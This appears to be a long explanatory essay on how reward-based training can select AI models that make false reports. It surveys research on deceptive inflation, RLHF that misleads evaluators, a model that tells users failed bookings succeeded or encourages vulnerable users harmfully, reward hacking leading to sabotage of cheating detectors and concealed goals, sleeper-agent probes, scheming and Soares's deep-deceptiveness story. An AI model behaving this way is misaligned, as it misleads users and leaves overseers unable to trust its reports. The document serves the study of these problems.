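Rewards also vary by chance, so p doesn't follow a smooth curve. Fabbricatore and Palyulin's full equation has a random part that corresponds to genetic drift, the chance changes in a small population. The random part shrinks faster than the selection part as the learning rate falls. With many small updates, lucky and unlucky rewards mostly cancel out and the bias remains, as it does when head office averages many years of reports.

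### Selecting between two policies in a real model

A real model has billions of parameters, not one, so it isn't obvious that training would behave like a contest between ready-made habits. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which they could observe such a contest.

They trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters in equal measure when responding to school-level science questions. Each question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, and Bob does the opposite. Each answer begins with the character's name, so readers can see which policy the model is using.

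Next they trained the model only on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers regardless of which name it used. The model soon answered as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%. On identical questions with label B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero. Training on B instead selected Bob and ruined performance on A.

Alice's refusals on B earned no reward in training, but they spread because they belonged to the same policy as her correct answers on A. Similarly, a promoted hospital manager brings all their other habits to the new post. So a false report could become common without earning any reward itself, if it comes with something that does.

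Barzdukas and colleagues designed their model to contain two distinct policies, and they say that natural failures may look quite different. In ordinary training, the policies may overlap, and training may change them as well as select between them.

They also prove two results for a simplified model with any number of fixed policies. Ordinary gradient ascent eventually suppresses every policy that earns less than the best. Among policies that tie for the best, those that started out more common pull further ahead while training suppresses the worse ones. The replicator equation would leave the ratio between tied policies unchanged. So if an honest and a dishonest way of reporting tie for the best, and a worse way also exists, ordinary training tends to amplify whichever of the two was already more common. If the two tied ways are the only options, their shares don't change.

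### When the model looks better than it is

The example with p has only one kind of false report. Lang and colleagues prove a more general result about training on what a person can see.

The true return of one run of a task, G, is what everything that happens in the run is worth to the user. Its observed return, G_obs, is what the user thinks the run is worth, given what they saw and what they believe about the parts they didn't see. J and J_obs are a policy's average G and G_obs over many runs. If people choose between runs by observed return, and developers train on those choices as though people had seen everything, the policy that scores best in training is the one with the highest J_obs.

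The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Averaging both over a policy's runs gives

J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

Now compare the truly best policy, which doesn't look best, with a worse policy that does. The worse policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the left-hand side is larger for it, and it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy raises overestimation and looks better as a result, and overjustification when a policy reduces underestimation at the expense of true performance. The theorem is that the policy that looks best must show at least one of the two, assuming each state of the world always looks the same to the user.

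Lang and colleagues' software-installation example is easier to follow with made-up values. A successful installation is worth 3 and happens half the time. A failure is worth −1 if the user sees the error message and −2 if the assistant hid it, because the user then carries on with a broken system. Not trying is worth 0. A user who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried.

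| What the assistant does | True return, average | Observed return, average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installs and shows any errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Doesn't try | 0.0 | −0.2 |

Hiding errors looks best to the user but is actually the second-best option. The user overestimates it by 0.9 on average, so this is deceptive inflation. It stops looking best once the user thinks there is at least a 50% chance that an empty log hides a failure. Lang and colleagues ran their own version of the example with simulated users of varying suspicion, and the assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the level of suspicion they had calculated.

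Too much suspicion causes the other problem. In a second example, a successful installation produces no message by default, and a wary user takes the silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job. Training then favours long, detailed logs that the user would prefer not to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to plan the next week. The extra detail doesn't give anyone a false belief. The theorem therefore proves only that a policy which looks best without being best must either deceive people or waste effort on impressing them, not that training on partial observations always produces deception.

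The gap between J_obs and J would close if the user knew exactly what policy the assistant followed, understood the environment and reasoned perfectly about both. In the installation example, a user who knew that the assistant always hid its errors would read every empty log as a sign of failure. The observed return of hiding errors would then fall to 0.5, its true value. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, because such a user could work out how good the policy was without looking at any logs. In cheap talk theory, head office isn't fooled for a similar reason.

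The policy keeps changing during training, so the user would have to keep updating their estimate of how often it hides errors. A user who learned from last month's logs that the assistant rarely hid errors would trust it too much this month, just as a head office that corrects reports by last round's average bias always corrects slightly too little.

### Where the comparison with promotion fails

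Promotion moves people between posts without changing them, whereas training changes a single model. In *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), Ringer compares reinforcement learning to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest. No dog ever gets a biscuit. Similarly, in the basic kind of training Ringer describes, the model never receives the reward, which is a number the training program uses to adjust it. But ordinary training selects among ways of responding within one model rather than among separate models, so a closer human comparison is a manager who tries several ways of counting over the years and keeps whichever ones please head office.

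A manager's way of counting spreads to other regions only if somebody copies it. A language model uses the same parameters for all its work, so rewarding false claims in programming tasks may also make them more likely in its answers to medical questions, even if nobody taught it to make them there. How far a habit will carry over is hard to predict, as the experiment with Alice and Bob illustrates.

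Gradient descent is also more directed, because it estimates for every parameter at once which way to move it to raise the reward. Promotion can choose only among habits that some manager already has. Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories changed by small random mutations, and most such changes would be useless.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, relates gradient descent to selection. Selection changes a population's average trait by the slope of success against the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. As the population shrinks towards a single point, the slope becomes an ordinary gradient, and something other than the variance must set the step size. In training the algorithm sets it, whereas in natural selection the variance comes from real differences between individuals. Frank describes the shared form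 as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so it doesn't establish on its own that models and organisations will end up with similar faults.

Training still needs some variety in the model's outputs, because it can't reward a false claim that the model never makes. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, think this is why many current models probably finish training without learning some tricks that would have earned more reward.

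A comment on *Models Don't "Get Reward"* points out that gradient descent favours broad regions of parameter space in which many neighbouring models also do fairly well, rather than selecting evenly among all the models that would score well. This weakens any argument that deceptive models must be likely because so many are possible.

Gradient descent also runs for far more rounds than promotion does. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first update in the example raises p from 5% by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and one round of promotion can have a much larger effect. But at one round every three years, 3,900 rounds of promotion would take nearly 12,000 years. Small reward differences can therefore determine what a model does, though no organisation would last long enough to select for them.

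Developers' biggest advantage over head office is that they can keep earlier versions of a model, go back to one, change the reward and train again. Head office can't return its managers to the way they counted five years ago. Developers can also give copies of one model different experiences and compare the results. Because people can't be copied, researchers can't run this comparison on the Chinese mayors, though it would settle many of the questions about them.

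Retraining fixes a fault only if the new training reaches it. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that treated tasks differently depending on the year in the prompt. Training on tasks from 2025 improved its answers for that year but left it underperforming on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Training it next on 2026 tasks did not improve its answers for 2027.

Going back also introduces a form of selection much closer to promotion. Developers test their models, discard those that do badly and deploy those that do well. Mallen and Shlegeris think earlier discussions paid too little attention to this. This selection can remove models with faults that the tests reveal, but it can also favour models whose faults don't show up in tests, just as head office promotes managers whose reports it has no reason to question. A developer who keeps adjusting the training until the model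 passes may end up with one that has learned to recognise tests.

### Pope's objection to evolutionary analogies

Some researchers distrust any argument from evolution to AI. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) responds to one such argument. Human abilities grew very slowly for most of our history and then much faster, and some people expect AI systems to make a similar leap during training, after which methods for keeping them safe would stop working.

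Pope argues that the human leap happened because evolution works on two levels. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning disappears when the animal dies, and only small changes in the genes carry over. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. If culture preserved even one ten-thousandth of what people learned, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than the genes. Human abilities grew rapidly once culture could preserve learning in this way. Developers don't train billions of short-lived learners and then delete them, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same leap in AI. Pope says we shouldn't cite evolution, even as an illustration, where we understand the mechanism and it doesn't apply to AI.

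*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard is far too strict. If understanding the mechanism behind one historical case made it useless as evidence about other cases, we would have to reject most arguments from past cases. Critics of the evolution analogy don't apply that rule to other subjects. Pope's contrast between humans and other animals is also too sharp, since many songbirds, for instance, learn their songs from older birds.

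The claim that training can favour false reports mostly survives Pope's objection, because it doesn't rest on what happened in evolution. We derived the replicator equation from a model's parameters, and p would still go from 5% to 95% if the equation had another name. The mechanism is present in AI training, as Pope's test requires.

The objection is stronger against borrowing anything beyond the equation. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, for example, the collapse of effort depended on old laboratories closing and successful ones being copied. Nothing in ordinary gradient descent corresponds to that, so the simulation gives little reason to expect a model's care to decline in the same pattern. Pope thinks learning within one person's lifetime is a much better guide to AI training than evolution, which is another reason to compare a model with one manager's changing habits rather than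 with a whole service that promotes some people and passes over others.

### Do models pursue reward?

Training can make a model deceptive even if the model doesn't pursue reward, as the example with p shows. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether trained models do pursue reward. The answer affects whether we should compare these models to the loose counters or to the managers who trimmed their lists to win promotion.

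Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) challenges the assumption that clever systems trained with reward will seek reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its computations are mostly about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns what the button does, it will have no history of acting to get the button pressed.

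Turner gives two reasons to doubt that training, by selecting for agents that get a lot of reward, will eventually produce agents that want it. Evolution selected for leaving many descendants, yet most people don't make that their main aim. And if a robot gets reward only when it reaches the one red object in a room, training selects just as strongly for going to red objects as for seeking reward.

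Turner uses the comparison with evolution only as a counterexample to the general claim that selecting for something always produces an agent that wants it. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, whatever process produced it, so the comparison works even though Pope's rule would seem to forbid it here too. But it doesn't show how likely reward-seeking is in language models.

Ringer found that the usual account of deception in RLHF treats two different cases as one. In the first, people approve of an action they would have rejected had they known more, and training makes that action more common. In the second, training produces a model with its own goal, closely tied to what the overseer rewards, and the model deceives people to achieve it. The false claims in the example with p belong to the first case, which is a selection effect. The second case is closer to an incentive effect,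 although selection produced the goal.

Turner's argument has a gap for language models. Unlike a robot that has only handled rubbish and knows nothing about reward, a language model has read a great deal about reward, graders and AI training before anyone starts to reward it. If it already sometimes reasons about what a grader wants, and this reasoning leads to good scores, training can strengthen it. Turner admitted in 2022 to not having worked out what difference such prior reading would make.

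Mallen and Shlegeris leave the outcome open. In their behavioural selection model, three kinds of motivation could do equally well in training:

- The model may pursue reward, or something very close to it such as being chosen for deployment.
- It may have some other long-term goal and behave well in order to be deployed and gain power. Mallen and Shlegeris call such a model a schemer.
- It may have a patchwork of narrower habits that between them earn as much reward as the others.

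This list usually doesn't include what the developers wanted. If following instructions honestly earns slightly less reward than exploiting the overseer's mistakes, selection works against it. But other influences also matter, including the text a model first learned from. Mallen and Shlegeris also don't expect training to run long enough to produce whatever would earn the maximum reward.

One reason to expect more reward-seeking over time is that it is useful on every kind of task. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task. A trick that earns an extra 0.15 reward on one kind gets stronger only when that kind comes up. Reasoning about what the grader rewards might earn an extra 0.15 on all of them, and would then get stronger 100 times as fast, provided that what the model learns from one kind of task carries over to the rest. *Physics of RL* formalizes this idea in a toy model and adds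 that some motivations may win because they improve quickly with practice, even if they earn little at first. A model that thinks explicitly about reward may be quicker to find new ways of getting it.

The behavioural selection model also leaves things out. The most important omission, according to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, is that a capable AI might reflect on its own motivations and change them. That would be a further departure from the example with p, in which rewards determine everything.

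The best evidence so far comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, papers and textbooks to give them opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python code, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the longer way. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. If each copy then writes loops the way it believes its grader rewards, the researchers count the size of the difference as reward-seeking.

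They needed two copies because one would be ambiguous. A model that has just read many documents about compact loops might write more such loops simply because the documents primed it to, or because it assumes the user likes them too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, every version showed almost no preference between them. So training seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

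The result extended to honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. A late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed that the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task at all costs, while an early version behaved much the same with either belief.

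Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. The gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for an unmodified open model, gpt-oss-120b, and 86 points for a version that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. The gap changed far less for a second model trained this way, whose makers also thought it had learned the behaviour less deeply. When Højmark's team trained models to flatter one authority, the largest gap on short programming tasks favoured that authority.

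This is good evidence that some training makes models respond to what they believe is rewarded, but it doesn't show that they value reward for its own sake. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), counts any behaviour that changes with beliefs about the grader, which would include a scheming model that pleases the grader for some other purpose. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer is stricter. One example from Højmark and colleagues comes close to meeting it. A late version of the model, asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray note saying that a grader rewarded even ones, and answered 4. But a single answer can't establish that a model reliably prefers reward to doing the task.

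The experiments resemble the test of intent in the hospital example, where head office guarantees the promotion and sees whether the counting changes. A purely habitual false claim should stay the same when the model's beliefs about the grader change. Højmark and colleagues describe such a habit, in which a model learns to mark difficult software tests as "skip" without reasoning about the scoring. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour when its beliefs changed, so it was more like the managers who trimmed their lists.

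The same training process can produce both kinds of model. A developer who rewards accepted claims may at first strengthen only a careless habit of claiming success. With enough further training on varied tasks, the same rewards may strengthen reasoning about which claims the grader will accept. By then, the model might intend the deception even if the developer still doesn't.

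## What have experiments with language models found?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short clips of the hand and chose the better one, and the training program rewarded what they seemed to like. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

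The true outcome was whether the hand held the object, and the reported outcome was the picture on the screen. Presumably an early movement happened to line up the hand and the object on the screen, a viewer approved, and training made such movements more common. The network controlling the hand was not trained on any text about people or cameras, so it makes little sense to say that it meant to fool anyone. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

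*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people working on them, many because the reward captured only part of what those people wanted. We can't tell from this collection how common such surprises are. Language models are a harder case than the robot hand because they were trained on a great deal of text about lying and being graded.

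### Training that raised approval but not correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on approval makes a language model better at misleading real people. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every official test, an average of 34 per program.

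The reading model was a version of Llama 2 and the programming model a version of DeepSeek-Coder, each with about 7 billion parameters. Both first learned to imitate existing examples. The researchers then trained them with one of three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies.
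- For programming, a simple rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

A pilot study suggests that the programming rule is fair, even if it looks crude. People in the study checked programs by writing 2.4 simple tests on average. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

The researchers then hired people to judge the models' work from before and after this training, without telling them which was which. On the reading task, 35 native English speakers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. On the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

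| Before and after training | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, evaluators' judgments ended up less accurate than chance. The evaluators worked at least as hard as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

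Even before the training, the reading model made up evidence, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Afterwards the made-up evidence was more convincing, such as false statistics about the economic benefits of free academic journals. The model's arguments also defended one answer throughout, whereas earlier ones had sometimes switched to the other.

The programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests. One wrong program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3%, yet its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

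For comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness instead. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose far less than before. So the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, seems responsible for the larger rise in false positives, as we would expect from Lang and colleagues' theorem about observed returns.

These false reports seem to be a product of selection. Nobody told the models to mislead, and the reading model gave its answer before its argument, so it had no room to plan a deception in writing.

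### Did the reading model ever have a chance to be right?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report a serious problem with the reading results, which they found when they tried to build on the original code. During training, the software cut each story to its first 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86% to 88% of these excerpts did not contain enough information to settle the questions. The reward models received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the training with the general reward, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

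The shortened stories were an extreme version of the hospital example, in which promotion among managers of nearly equal quality selected mostly for flattering figures. The model's answers could hardly differ in how well they reflected the story, and the grader couldn't have noticed if they had, so the reward depended almost entirely on how persuasive the answers were.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the grader the whole story. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they still didn't see the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. This suggests the original result was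 fragile.

The original team said that the graders' limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check long texts either. This is reasonable to study, but the paper doesn't explain this and presents the set-up as standard practice. A developer who wanted correct answers would not normally hide the text from the model.

Chandna and colleagues' criticism also has limits, because they repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. Their experiment can't rule out that a model with 72% accuracy might still argue more convincingly when it is wrong. They accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and question only whether the original study shows this happening in a realistic setting.

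The programming results hold up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But they did not test whether this explains the results, and the training rule matched what evaluators actually did. The main weakness is that there were only ten evaluators. Nine of them made more errors after the model's training, and a change this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty if the training had no effect.

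The reading experiments show what training on approval selects when neither the model nor its grader can find out the truth. They don't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming experiment is better evidence that it can happen when the model has most of what it needs.

### What the failed detector says about intent

Wen and colleagues also tried to catch their model with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is in a particular state, such as writing code that it has learned to sabotage. Earlier researchers had tested a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model that its makers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Given one flawed and one sound output, that probe gave the flawed one a higher suspicion score 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

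Wen and colleagues modified the method to improve it. The modified version still worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than chance on their own model.

The probe may well have failed because the model had no intent to mislead. A fairly small model that often fails at hard programming problems may be unable to tell which of its programs are wrong. It would then resemble the hospital manager who reports 12 weeks and believes that figure. But the probe would also fail if the model represented its errors in a different form. The trigger switches a sleeper agent between two sharply different ways of behaving, and the probe may detect that switch rather than falsehood.

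The result does show that success at detecting planted deception doesn't reliably predict success at detecting deception that arises from selection. To learn about intent, researchers could offer the model a version of the private bet by asking it which of its programs are correct when it gets no reward for being persuasive. If it could reliably pick out the wrong ones, it had passed off work that it could recognise as faulty. Otherwise, sincere error would be the better explanation.

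### Learning to please the user

In Wen's experiments, the model had no information about the people judging it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a model that learns from its own users' feedback and receives some information about who they are. Carroll, who has also criticized Wen's study, regards feedback from users as a different and more worrying case than feedback from paid evaluators.

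The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and later some larger models, on conversations with simulated users. In each round, they trained the model towards the conversations users rated best and away from those rated worst, and discarded most of the rest. This method is unusually similar to promotion because it selects whole conversations by their reported outcome.

In one setting, users asked the model to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. At first the model usually admitted the failure, and users gave it lower ratings. Within a few rounds of training, it was telling users that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to act as if it had never tried to book, or to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When the researchers filtered the worst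 conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings and discouraged users from making them instead.

In another setting, users sought help with problems such as drinking or gambling, and the researchers made only 2% of them respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else sound advice. Each conversation included some background about the user, so training could select one habit for vulnerable people and another for the rest. A model that had to treat all users alike couldn't have gained from harmful encouragement, because it would have lost the approval of the other 98%. The trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and abusive language.

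The researchers then let a model trained in this second setting write its reasoning before replying, which it hadn't done during training. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's own description of the problem. Quite often it also expressed willingness to manipulate people for those people's own benefit. In rare cases it gave openly harmful reasons.

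If we take these notes literally, some of the deception was intentional. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and Williams and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion. Training had rewarded only the replies, not the notes, so the most natural reading is that it selected the behaviour and the justifications came with it. The army officers who stopped seeing a false signature as a lie may have gone through something similar.

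All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. The experiment therefore shows that user feedback can lead a model that started out well behaved to lie, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in commercial products.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, read two versions of each message and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version and the reasoning the model had written before it. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then compared new messages with the source material and flagged false claims.

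| Share of messages with false claims | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales pitches, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitches, Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Campaign statements, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts, Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

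The false claims were often small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product page didn't mention the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The prompts included instructions to stay truthful.

The paper's summary makes these results sound more dramatic than they are. It reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation alongside a 7.5% rise in engagement. The increase was from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, or about three more false posts in every hundred. The figures for sales and elections also combine different training runs. For sales, the summary pairs a 6.3% gain from one method with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation from the other. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

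Two of the results don't fit the claim that models become less honest as they become more successful. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by half even though its pitches hardly won any more often, so selection for winning probably doesn't explain the rise. The test covered 1,024 products, and the number of misleading pitches went from about nine to about fifteen. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Perhaps its false claims had been clumsy and put readers off, in which case selecting for approval would remove them, just as promotion would remove flattering managers if they were much worse at the job.

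The results for elections are more consistent, since both models won more often and made more false claims under both methods. El and Zou also tested one of the sales models with real people, who preferred its pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing, but not that the false claims were the reason.

Selection explains these results at least as well as strategy does. If the models were working out what the audience wanted to hear, teaching them to predict its comments should have made the false claims clearly worse, but on average the two methods had similar effects. The training could still have strengthened deliberate exaggeration, because it reinforced the models' written reasoning as well as their messages.

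### When guessing earns more than admitting ignorance

A grader can encourage false reports even if it never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly, it will score 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most influential tests of language models score answers this way. Developers who train and choose models to do well on these tests will favour models that guess.

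OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on a test of short factual questions. The older model almost always answered, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking them by correct answers would put the older model first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

A guess becomes misleading when the model presents it as knowledge. The selection behind this needs no reasoning about the grader.

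### From cheating on tests to hiding its aims

In experiments so far, models have mostly learned the behaviour that the reward favoured. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that learning to produce false reports of success can also change how a model behaves in other situations.

Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training where such cheating was possible. One trick ends a program early with a signal that makes the tests appear to have passed. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. Around the same time, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the researchers asked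 about its goals, it often reasoned privately about hiding them.

This case involves both selection and reasoning. Training selected for false test results by rewarding them, but the model had also read about the tricks beforehand and could work out when to use them. The later sabotage involved explicit plans to mislead. This intent, which the developers never rewarded directly, grew out of the habit of producing false results, which they had rewarded.

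The added documents make the experiment somewhat artificial, although ordinary models are also trained on internet text about cheating. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest that the effect spreads because a model that exploits one grader after another may learn to treat satisfying the grader as a separate problem from doing the task. This would also fit the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, in which later versions of o3 became more responsive to what they believed the grader would reward. The explanation remains a hypothesis, and training on a single narrow trick might never teach anything so general.

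### How firm are the overseer's own preferences?

Most of these accounts assume that people who compare two outputs know which one they prefer. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this assumption with a trick from psychology. Fifty people read pairs of AI replies, chose the better one in each pair, and then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, the new page secretly presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

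Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen a reply explaining why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

This doesn't mean that 91% of preferences are wrong, or that people had no reasons for their first choices. Real training programs don't swap people's answers, and an online worker may notice something odd and not mention it. By a broader count, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. It may be more telling that participants agreed with the existing labels on these pairs only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

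Using AI models as judges doesn't remove the weakness. Wu tested fifteen of them, and most noticed when the experimenter calmly misreported their choice. But when the experimenter reported the choice correctly and pressed them to change it, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

Wu also measured how unreliable labels affect a reward model by reversing some of them at random. Reversing 10% lowered the model's accuracy at predicting preferences by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer could easily miss the damage. Random errors don't themselves favour false reports, but they weaken the part of the reward that reflects quality, so other influences matter more. When Wu reversed half of the labels, which left no information about quality, the reward model tended to give higher scores to longer replies.

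In a final test, each reward model chose the best of up to 64 replies to the same prompt, and a reward model trained on the unaltered labels scored that choice. The model trained with half the labels reversed chose no better than chance. But the scores it gave its own choices rose as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

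## What reduces the effect, removing the intent or checking the reports?

Anyone who wants fewer false reports can try to remove the intent to mislead, by hiring honest managers or training a model not to think about deceiving people. They can also check the reports and penalize false ones.

In the one-round model of promotion, the promoted tenth of managers had an average bias of 0.29 weeks. Suppose half of the variance in bias came from deliberate lying and half from habits that managers had never questioned. If head office ended all the lying, the promoted managers would still have an average bias of 0.15 weeks. Audits that halved the variance would lower the average bias by the same amount, and better audits could also reduce the remaining variance.

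With AI there is a further worry, which is that deception might return after training has apparently removed it.

### Training a model not to think deceptive thoughts

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, described a problem he called deep deceptiveness. He was answering researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think they could simply train a model not to deceive.

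If deceiving its operators would help an AI achieve its aims, then in Soares's view that is a fact about the AI's situation, and a system that is good at finding and using facts will tend to find it. Even if developers penalise every thought that looks deceptive, they can't penalise the general habits that make the system useful, such as investigating delays or restating a hard problem in a simpler form. Those habits can combine into a deceptive plan even though none of them is deceptive by itself.

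Soares tells a story about an AI that designs experiments for a biology laboratory. Training has taught it to drop any thought that leads towards deceiving people, so it can't think about the operators who review its instructions. It notices only that some instructions meet long delays, which it treats as an ordinary obstacle. Its attempts to understand the delays keep breaking off, so it restates the problem in abstract terms, as it has done with other hard problems. The aversion was never trained on problems in that form, so it isn't triggered. The AI then finds a plan that shortens the delays, which works because the operators look less closely.

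Soares calls this story fanciful and doesn't expect real systems to think this way. He claims that any set of mental tools good enough for difficult research can combine in ways its developers didn't foresee.

This differs from selection, which needs past cases that earned a reward, such as false claims that an overseer accepted. In Soares's story, training rewarded the separate habits on tasks where they were harmless, and the AI first combined them into a deceptive plan in the laboratory. A developer could search the whole training record and find no successful deception.

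Soares sees two ways out. Developers could make it so that deceiving people would not help the AI with any of its aims. Or, if deception would still help, they could make sure that the AI never combines its habits in a way that takes advantage of this. He thinks most people who expect honesty training to work are counting on the second option. He thinks it requires a much deeper understanding of the AI's thinking than they suppose, though he doesn't call it impossible.

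### Could honesty become an aim in itself?

The main reply to Soares is that training might give an AI a real aim of being honest, instead of a reflex against certain thoughts. The AI would then use its intelligence to notice when a plan might mislead someone, even if it had reached the plan indirectly. Similarly, people who take a rule seriously refuse when a colleague suggests paying a contractor to break it for them, because they recognise the suggestion as a way round the rule.

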